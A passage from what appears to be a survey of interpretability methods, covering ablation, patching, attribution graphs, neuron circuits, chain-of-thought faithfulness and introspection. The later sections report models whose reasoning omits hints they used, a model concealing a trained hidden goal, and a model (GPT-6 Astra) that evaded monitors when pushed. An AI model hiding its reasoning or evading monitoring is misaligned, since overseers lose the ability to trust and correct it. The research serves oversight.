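A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Freezing the other parts at their averages is also a fairly mild test. The circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent.

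### Does the part belong to the network or to the tool?

Autoencoder features are the least certain to be part of the network. The autoencoder is a separate network, trained separately, and changing its seed or size changes many of the features. Some features persist through such changes and also affect the original network's output when researchers turn them up or down, as in the GPT-4o example. These features probably reflect something in the network, but researchers need separate evidence for each one.

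VPD's pieces are closer to the network, because together with a small remainder they add up to its real weights. But many different sets of pieces add up to the same weights. Splitting A's piece in two doesn't change A, and VPD splits it only because its penalty is lower when pieces are seldom needed. I think that penalty is a reasonable choice, since each half then describes one side of the comparison, but another researcher could choose a different one without being wrong about A.

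In a weight-sparse model, the nine connections that close a string already exist before the search for a circuit, and the search only sets the circuit's boundary. But almost nobody would use such a model. To study a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a smaller effect.

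This suggests that the dense model also represents the kind of mark, but not that it uses the same nine connections. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so for the models people actually use, we again have to ask what the tool has added.

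## Testing a proposed mechanism by changing the network

Even if we can interpret a feature, a neuron or a piece of a weight matrix, the network may not use it in the way we propose. To test this, researchers change the part and observe the output, as they did with Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Ablation* removes a part by holding its activation at a fixed value, usually 0 or an average. *Activation patching* replaces the part's activation with the one it had on a different input. Anyone who has the weights can run either experiment, but the result depends on which inputs they test and which values they insert.

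### Ablation and patching in two small networks

To ablate a hidden unit, we run the network on an input, overwrite that unit's activation, let all the later steps recompute, and compare the new output with the normal one. Patching takes one more run:

1. Run the network on a source input and record its activations.
2. Run it on a second input, but insert the recorded activation at the chosen place.
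3. Let the later steps recompute, and compare the result with the normal output for the second input.

The table shows both methods applied to networks A and B at the input (1, 0), where each network normally outputs 1. The averages over the four binary inputs are 0.25 for both of A's hidden units, and 1 and 0.25 for B's.

| Change at (1, 0) | A: y | B: y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| h1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
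| h2 set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 set to its average | 0.25 | 1 |
| h2 set to its average | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| h1 taken from (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| h2 taken from (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

When x1 is larger than x2, setting A's h1 to 0 changes the output, but setting h2 to 0 does not. Someone who tested only such inputs would conclude that A doesn't need h2. But at (0, 1), A's output comes entirely from h2, and setting h2 to 0 makes the output 0. An ablation measures a unit's effect only on the inputs tested, so a unit that is off on all of them will look useless.

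The result also depends on the replacement value, much as attributions depend on the baseline. At (1, 0), B's h1 seems essential if we replace it with 0 but irrelevant if we replace it with its average, because its value there already equals the average.

Patching h2 from (1, 1) into B gives −1, which B never outputs on the four binary inputs. B does output −1 when its inputs total 3, but its hidden activations are then 3 and 2. The patch makes both activations 1, which no input can do, because h2 is 1 only when the inputs total 2, and h1 is then 2. The result correctly shows that the output subtracts h2 twice, but it doesn't describe anything B does without patching. This is a bigger problem in a deep network, where the later layers receive a combination of activations that they never received in training, and their response may have little to do with the mechanism we wanted to test.

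Researchers usually want to know whether a part is *necessary* for a behaviour, meaning the behaviour fails without it, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning the behaviour remains when everything else is removed. At (1, 0), A's h1 is both. At (1, 1), B's h2 is necessary but not sufficient, since B outputs 2 when h2 is removed and −2 when only h2 is kept. A part can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a network ran two copies of A and returned the larger answer, either copy would be enough, and removing one would not change the answer.

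Average scores can hide failures. With only h1 left on, A still gives the right answer on three of the four binary inputs but fails completely on the fourth.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of these tests on a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the studies that extended circuit research to language models. It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated.

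They measured the *logit difference* between the right name and the wrong one. A logit is the score a model gives a word before it converts all the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then patched each head's activation from the second version into the first, but only along chosen routes, such as the route from the head to the output that passes through no other head. This is called *path patching*. Once they had found the heads that directly affected the output, they looked for the heads that affected those. The main steps, in the order in which the model runs them, are:

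1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record where the name appeared before.
2. At the last word, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) pick up this record and reduce the next group's attention to "John".
3. *Name mover heads* therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Other experiments supported these roles. When Wang and colleagues patched the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They also used the weights to check whether the name movers copy names. For each of the three name movers, the product W_O·W_V, which determines what a head adds, put the attended name among the model's top five words more than 95% of the time. The figure for an average head was less than 20%.

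The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the classes, *previous token heads* and *induction heads*, work together as a second way to detect the repeated name. *Negative name movers* make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. *Backup name movers* normally do something else, and copy the right name only when the regular name movers are turned off.

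Wang and colleagues held the heads outside the circuit at their averages over the sentences with unrelated names, and the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Those averages contain the grammar of the sentence, so the circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. They also left all the layers of ordinary neurons running. When they removed all of these layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task.

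The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They repeated the correct name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

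### Backup heads and scores that depend on the method

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they switched off all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. A small effect from an ablation therefore doesn't show that the removed part contributed little.

They suspected *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop spares. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and co-authors, 2023) found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and co-authors, 2023) gave a partial explanation for GPT-2 small. One of the negative name movers lowers a word's score if the word has appeared in the text and earlier layers already predict it. When the name movers are off, it suppresses the right name less,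 so the name recovers some of its lost score without any spare part switching on.

In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads, they found one that made the logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

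A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Random removals showed that the smaller circuit was much less complete, so ranking the two by how much behaviour they recovered would have favoured the worse account.

Even GPT-2's own success rate depends on the measure. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of sentence. This is probably lower than 99.3% because the right name had to be more probable than every other word, not just the other name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller and co-authors, 2024) found that a circuit's score can also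 change a lot with seemingly minor details of the ablation, such as whether researchers remove heads or the connections between them. The 87% therefore depends partly on the test that Wang and colleagues chose.

### Attribution graphs

Finding the indirect-object circuit took many similar sentences and an experiment for each group of heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method at Anthropic that starts from a single prompt and returns a graph of the steps that led to the next word. It works like this:

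1. **Build a replacement model.** Put a trained cross-layer transcoder in place of the model's layers of neurons.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as *error nodes*, and freeze the attention weights at the values they had in the original model.
3. **Draw the graph.** Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next words. The strength of an edge is the activation of the node it comes from, multiplied by the weight that links the two nodes.
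4. **Prune it.** Keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

Freezing the attention weights and a few other values leaves only additions and multiplications between one feature and the next, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. If we drew the last step of B this way for the input (1, 1), h1 would contribute 2·1 = 2 and h2 1·(−2) = −2, for a total of 0.

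The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. Without the corrections, it predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out easy prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the two models' outputs match exactly, but this is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but may still leave hundreds of nodes.

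*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to "Austin", so Claude might simply associate the two cities.

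The graph describes the corrected replacement, so the researchers still had to test it on Claude. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The experiment is good evidence that, on this prompt, Claude represents the state in one step and uses it to find the capital in a later one.

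An experiment on addition fit the proposed mechanism less closely. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, although researchers can't predict from the graph exactly what interfering with one will do.

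Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change and got much worse over many layers. The case studies used a lenient test, in which the researchers typically changed several features at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also often set features to the negative of their normal activation, a value no feature reaches by itself, so the objection about unnatural internal states applies here too.

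Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

Some of the method's failures follow from its design. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but because the method takes the attention weights as given, it doesn't show that Claude attended to that word because it followed "Aunt" last time. Path patching, by contrast, had shown why the name movers attended to "Mary". In another case, Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

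Other groups can now check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version for openly available models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Circuits made of neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and introduces its own errors. Neurons are already part of the network, but researchers had believed that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that this belief came partly from their measurement methods.

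Their main task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They scored any set of neurons S by the share of this preference that it preserves:

share(S) = [ m(S) − m(∅) ] / [ m(M) − m(∅) ]

m(S) is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb when the neurons in S run normally and the rest are held at their average activations. M is the set of all the neurons, and ∅ is the empty set. The circuit's share tests whether it is sufficient and is ideally 1, while the share of the neurons outside it tests whether the circuit is necessary and is ideally 0.

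We can apply this to A, with the output as m, h1 as the proposed circuit, and 0 as the replacement value. At (1, 0) the two shares are 1 and 0, the best possible result. At (0, 1) they are 0 and 1, the worst possible result. Over both inputs together, they are 0.5 and 0.5.

In Llama, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1 and 0. Two changes of method made this possible. First, Arora and colleagues used individual neurons' activations, whereas earlier comparisons had used the outputs of a layer of neurons, each of which is a sum over many neurons. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they chose which neurons to include using a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation instead of Integrated Gradients. With both changes, neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features.

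They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of the same model. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. Finding such a step with two methods in different models is encouraging, but in both cases the researchers started from a question whose intermediate step they already knew.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of neurons without choosing the tasks in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and used gradients to pick the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. This gave thousands of groups of up to 128 neurons, which they tested on new prompts.

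The tests measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move from their original values, using a quantity called the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. In a chosen set of layers, a group had to pass three tests:

- **Necessity:** setting the group to 0 moves the predictions by at least 0.7.
- **Layer necessity:** setting nearly all the neurons in these layers to 0 also moves them by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.
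- **Sufficiency:** setting the neurons outside the group to 0 moves the predictions by at most 0.2.

The second and third tests leave on a few neurons that influence the model on a large share of all prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Without the group, the model might continue "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". On typical prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons moved the predictions by 4.99. Keeping those six and four of the widely influential neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers, moved the predictions by only 0.053.

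Testing these six neurons one at a time would not have revealed the mechanism. When only the group and the always-on neurons were active in those layers, removing any one member made almost no difference because the others compensated. Other groups depend more on individual neurons. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

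At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. A group that passes in one layer explains what that layer contributed while the rest of the model ran normally, so the 10.3% figure is not the share of prompts whose whole prediction is explained. Some passes are also due to luck, because many groups and sets of layers could pass on each prompt. In a smaller experiment, groups made by shuffling neurons between the real groups still passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups.

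The prompts that no group covered may still have small circuits. Shilov and colleagues say their method could miss a circuit if the data contained too few examples of it or the gradients pointed to the wrong neurons. The covered prompts lean towards simple behaviour. Of those the researchers could classify, 31.3% involved common phrases and only 2.9% involved retrieving or calculating something.

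Their use of 0 as the replacement value makes the evidence for necessity weaker and the evidence for sufficiency stronger. Wang and colleagues had found that using 0 gave noisy results, since later layers may rely on a neuron's usual activation. A neuron can therefore seem necessary merely because 0 is an unusual value for it. In the sufficiency test, the prediction survived even though thousands of neurons had abnormal values.

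### Behaviour spread over many words

Each of these studies explains the choice of a single word, or part of one, although a language model's plan, proof or lie can run to thousands of words. Shilov and colleagues change neurons only at the last position of the prompt. With "2+5=", they would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions. An attribution graph covers earlier positions, but it also explains only one output.

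The first obstacle is the amount of work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Even at two hours for each word of output, a 500-word answer would take 1,000 hours, and someone would also have to work out how the 500 graphs fit together. Automation could reduce the work, but researchers would still have to decide how to design the experiment.

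We can measure the choice between "Mary" and "John" with one subtraction, but a long answer has no single alternative to compare it with. Researchers could instead score the whole text, for example by how deceptive it is, but the result would then depend on the scoring method as well as the circuit.

Patching results are also hard to interpret because each word a language model produces becomes part of its input. If a patch changes the third word of an answer, the model produces every later word from a different text. The patched part may cause a difference 100 words later directly, or only through the early word it changed. Researchers can separate these cases by forcing both runs to use the same words, but this also blocks any effect that passes through the words. When a model works through a problem in writing, much of what we want to explain may pass through them.

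## Asking a language model to explain itself

A language model can describe its own reasoning in words, which an image classifier cannot do. A user can get the description by asking one more question, without access to the weights. But training teaches a language model to write fluent, helpful text, and Barez and colleagues warn that its account of its reasoning may just follow the way people explain theirs.

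### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Suppose a model is asked for 36 + 59, writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1", and then answers 95. The text it writes becomes part of its input, so the written 1 may have helped to produce the 9 in 95. We can check by changing the carry to 0 in the text and letting the model continue. If it now answers 85, it was relying on the written carry.

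If the model answers 95 first and writes the same words afterwards, the words can't have helped produce the answer. They describe something that has already happened inside the network, and they are faithful only if the network carried a 1.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it got a sum of 95, describes the school method of carrying the 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did not use that method, since its attribution graph had parallel paths for the rough size and the last digit. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which people, too, confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

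A chain of thought is faithful only if the answer depends on the written steps and the steps don't conceal anything else that decided it. Lanham and co-authors tested the first condition in 2023 by cutting Claude's chains short or adding mistakes to them. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Lanham and co-authors treated a chain as post-hoc if damaging it left the answer unchanged. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that interpretation. An unchanged answer could also mean that the question was easy enough for the model to answer without writing anything.

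Anthropic used attribution graphs to check three of Claude's chains of thought against the computation that produced them. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph contained the step Claude described, taking the square root of 64. In another, the problem required the cosine of a large number. Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. Its written steps led to its answer but didn't show where the 0.8 came from. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's chain of thought ended at the new one.

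### Planted hints

Finding that omission took a detailed study of the network's internals. It is easier to introduce a cause ourselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and co-authors did this in 2023, for example by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The pattern changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned it.

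In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young's later study follows the same design:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

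Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question even though they were using one.

Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain's reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any chain that contained suitable keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models:

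| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is either the most acknowledged hint or the second least, depending on the procedure. The models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but then often argued for the answer on other grounds. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.7% of the chains faithful, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and different criteria for acknowledgment.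 The percentages therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. A model that is unsure may change its answer because the prompt is slightly different, and if it moves at random to one of the other three options, it will land on the hinted one a third of the time. Omitting the hint from the chain of thought would then be accurate. Young ran each question only once without a hint, which isn't enough to identify these cases.

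Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, which may be true, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

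A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on such questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that can't both have that answer, and justifying each with different reasoning. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

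### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful, since any readable account omits most of the computation. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains failed. But replacing the failed chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so many of these chains had influenced the answer.

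They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. Sampling more chains hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark. Even the 90% figure is compatible with most chains leaving the hint out. If every chain is equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per chain is enough to reach about 90% across 16 chains, and someone who reads only one chain will see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

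Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the written steps false. In Claude's cosine problem, multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4, but a reader of that chain would wrongly conclude that the answer depended on the cosine rather than on the user's suggestion. A lack of space doesn't explain every omission, because the unfaithful chains in Anthropic's study tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

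### Why long computations leave a written trace

The best argument for reading chains of thought is that when a task needs more sequential steps than a transformer has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Attention lets a position use activations from earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so every internal step moves closer to the output. Only a written token goes back to the first layer. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it has to write something, while 1,000 tokens allow up to 60,000. However, the intermediate results in the text are not necessarily in a form people can read.

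A chain of thought can also reveal an intention that would be hard to find in the activations at any one word. If a model writes that it will delete a log so that nobody notices an error, a monitor can flag the plan even if nobody knows how the network arrived at it. Young cites Baker and co-authors for the view that chains of thought can be useful for monitoring even if they don't exactly match the internal computation.

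The argument doesn't apply to computations short enough to fit inside the network. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, its activations represented "rabbit", the word it planned to end on. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted that representation, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A reader would have seen no sign of the plan until the last word. Following a hint, such as choosing C because a professor chose C, is also a short computation. Hint experiments therefore test chains of thought where this argument gives the least reason to trust them. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that explanations may be more faithful when the task requires reasoning.

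*Looped* transformers could weaken the argument. They run the same layers several times before writing the next token, so they can do more computation without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of this design in GPT-6 Astra alarmed safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque.

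### Monitoring in September 2026

OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chains of thought, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

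Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and in other tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But a drop in incriminating chains of thought is now weaker evidence of good behaviour, because it could also mean that the model reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

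Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In part of Anthropic's 2025 study, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but Young reports that their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Can a model report its internal states?

Researchers have also tested whether a model can report on its own activations. In *concept injection*, they add the activity pattern for a concept to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept. Some other models could too, but less often. In one example, where the concept was text in capital letters, Claude noticed the injection immediately, before its own words could have given it a clue.

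Control trials, with nothing injected, are essential because a model might agree with the researcher whether or not it detects anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model in its prompt that half the trials are controls. A model that always answered "yes" would be right about half the time, so the stricter score also requires it to name the injected word or something closely related, which is much harder to guess.

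A model trained to report an internal value can learn to give correct reports without using that value, and ordinary tests don't detect this. Suppose we give network B a second output, r, to report its second hidden unit, h2. We could set r = h2, or calculate r separately from the inputs as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Both reports are correct for every input. But if we hold h2 at 0 on the input (1, 1), the first report falls to 0, while the second stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on h2. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning leads language models to a similar *causal bypass*, in which the report doesn't come from the internal signal. Changing the signal during training reduced this, since a model that ignores the signal then gives wrong reports.

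Another approach is to test whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning that it knows something about itself that an outside observer with the same data does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. Binder and co-authors trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that a model can use information its behaviour doesn't reveal. Song and co-authors asked models to judge sentences, for instance by saying whether they were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' judgments did.

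In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe a target model's features and to predict the effects of changing its activations or deleting parts of its input. The target model generally explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works with its own representations, while any other model has to learn to translate them. The 2025 results fit this argument, since models more similar to the target explained its features better. More accurate descriptions are useful whether or not the ability counts as introspection.

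A model can also predict its own output without examining its activations. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words from a list of 50. Afterwards, the model could predict its first word when asked, although its training had included no requests for such predictions. It had apparently learned to associate each question with a word, and could use that association both to answer and to predict its answer.

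### Which claims a model's own words support

A model's prediction of its own behaviour is the easiest kind of statement to use, because we can check it by running the model. A model's answer can also be evidence of what information reached its output. If the model names an injected concept in its answer but doesn't name it in control trials, information about that concept must have reached the output.

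A chain of thought is more useful for suggesting what an answer might depend on than for ruling things out. For example, if it credits a professor mentioned in the prompt, we have good reason to remove the professor and see whether the answer changes, but we learn very little about whether the professor mattered if the chain doesn't mention them.

A chain of thought can be evidence of how a model reached its answer, but only for the steps that pass through the text, and only if editing those steps changes the answer as expected. Claims about the computation between one word and the next need separate evidence. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a self-report as a hypothesis. If a self-report attributes an answer to some feature, researchers should ablate that feature and see whether the answer changes. They also recommend rephrasing the question, because models can give contradictory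 explanations when the wording changes.

No model's self-report can support the claim that the report is complete. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy, but those results don't show what a model without such training leaves out. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and it tended not to reveal the goal when researchers asked directly.

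## Why one network admits several explanations, and what would count as understanding it

Networks A and B give the same binary answers by different steps, but anyone who reads their weights can tell them apart. It is harder to choose between several explanations of a *single* network when they all pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the evidence can determine its value, and interpretability researchers apply the word to explanations too.

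### 45,543 explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logic functions and tried to list every explanation that would pass the field's own tests. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first:** They took each possible subset of units and connections, deleted everything else, and kept the subsets that still gave every right answer. For each of these circuits, they then looked for all the ways to label its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the activations.
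- **Algorithm first:** They wrote down an algorithm for XOR and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. A match had to survive interventions, so copying a value from one input to another had to change the network's answer exactly as it changed the algorithm's.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways to place them in the network.

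Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. These medians exclude networks where no explanation passed. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, which wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. A network trained on a single logic function also has much spare capacity, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on up to four functions at once. It is harder to dismiss their finding that two different algorithms passed a causal test perfectly in the same network. The problem also persisted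 in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Why choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which the input x is 0 or 1:

- **Network G:** p = x, q = x, y = the larger of p and q

To test a circuit, we hold every hidden unit outside it at 0. The last two columns show what happens if we also try to force p or q to 1 while x is 0:

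| Parts kept | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, p forced to 1 | x = 0, q forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q (whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| q only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, "p only" and "q only" are both perfect. Preferring smaller circuits gives no reason to pick one over the other, and it rules out the only account that also gets the last two columns right.

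The paper turns this into a general definition. Someone who wants to explain a network has to choose which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations to allow, and how to measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest score. If we ask only about ordinary inputs, three explanations of G tie at 0. If we also ask about forced values, only one is left. Adding questions can remove perfect explanations but never create new ones, so more varied interventions are the natural remedy. In G we can see which interventions to try. In a large network, where the spare routes may operate only on some inputs, finding the right interventions is an open problem.

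### Two readings of networks that combine permutations

The best-documented disagreement concerns networks that combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. The 120 possible permutations form a group called S5. The network receives two of them, a and b, and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers:
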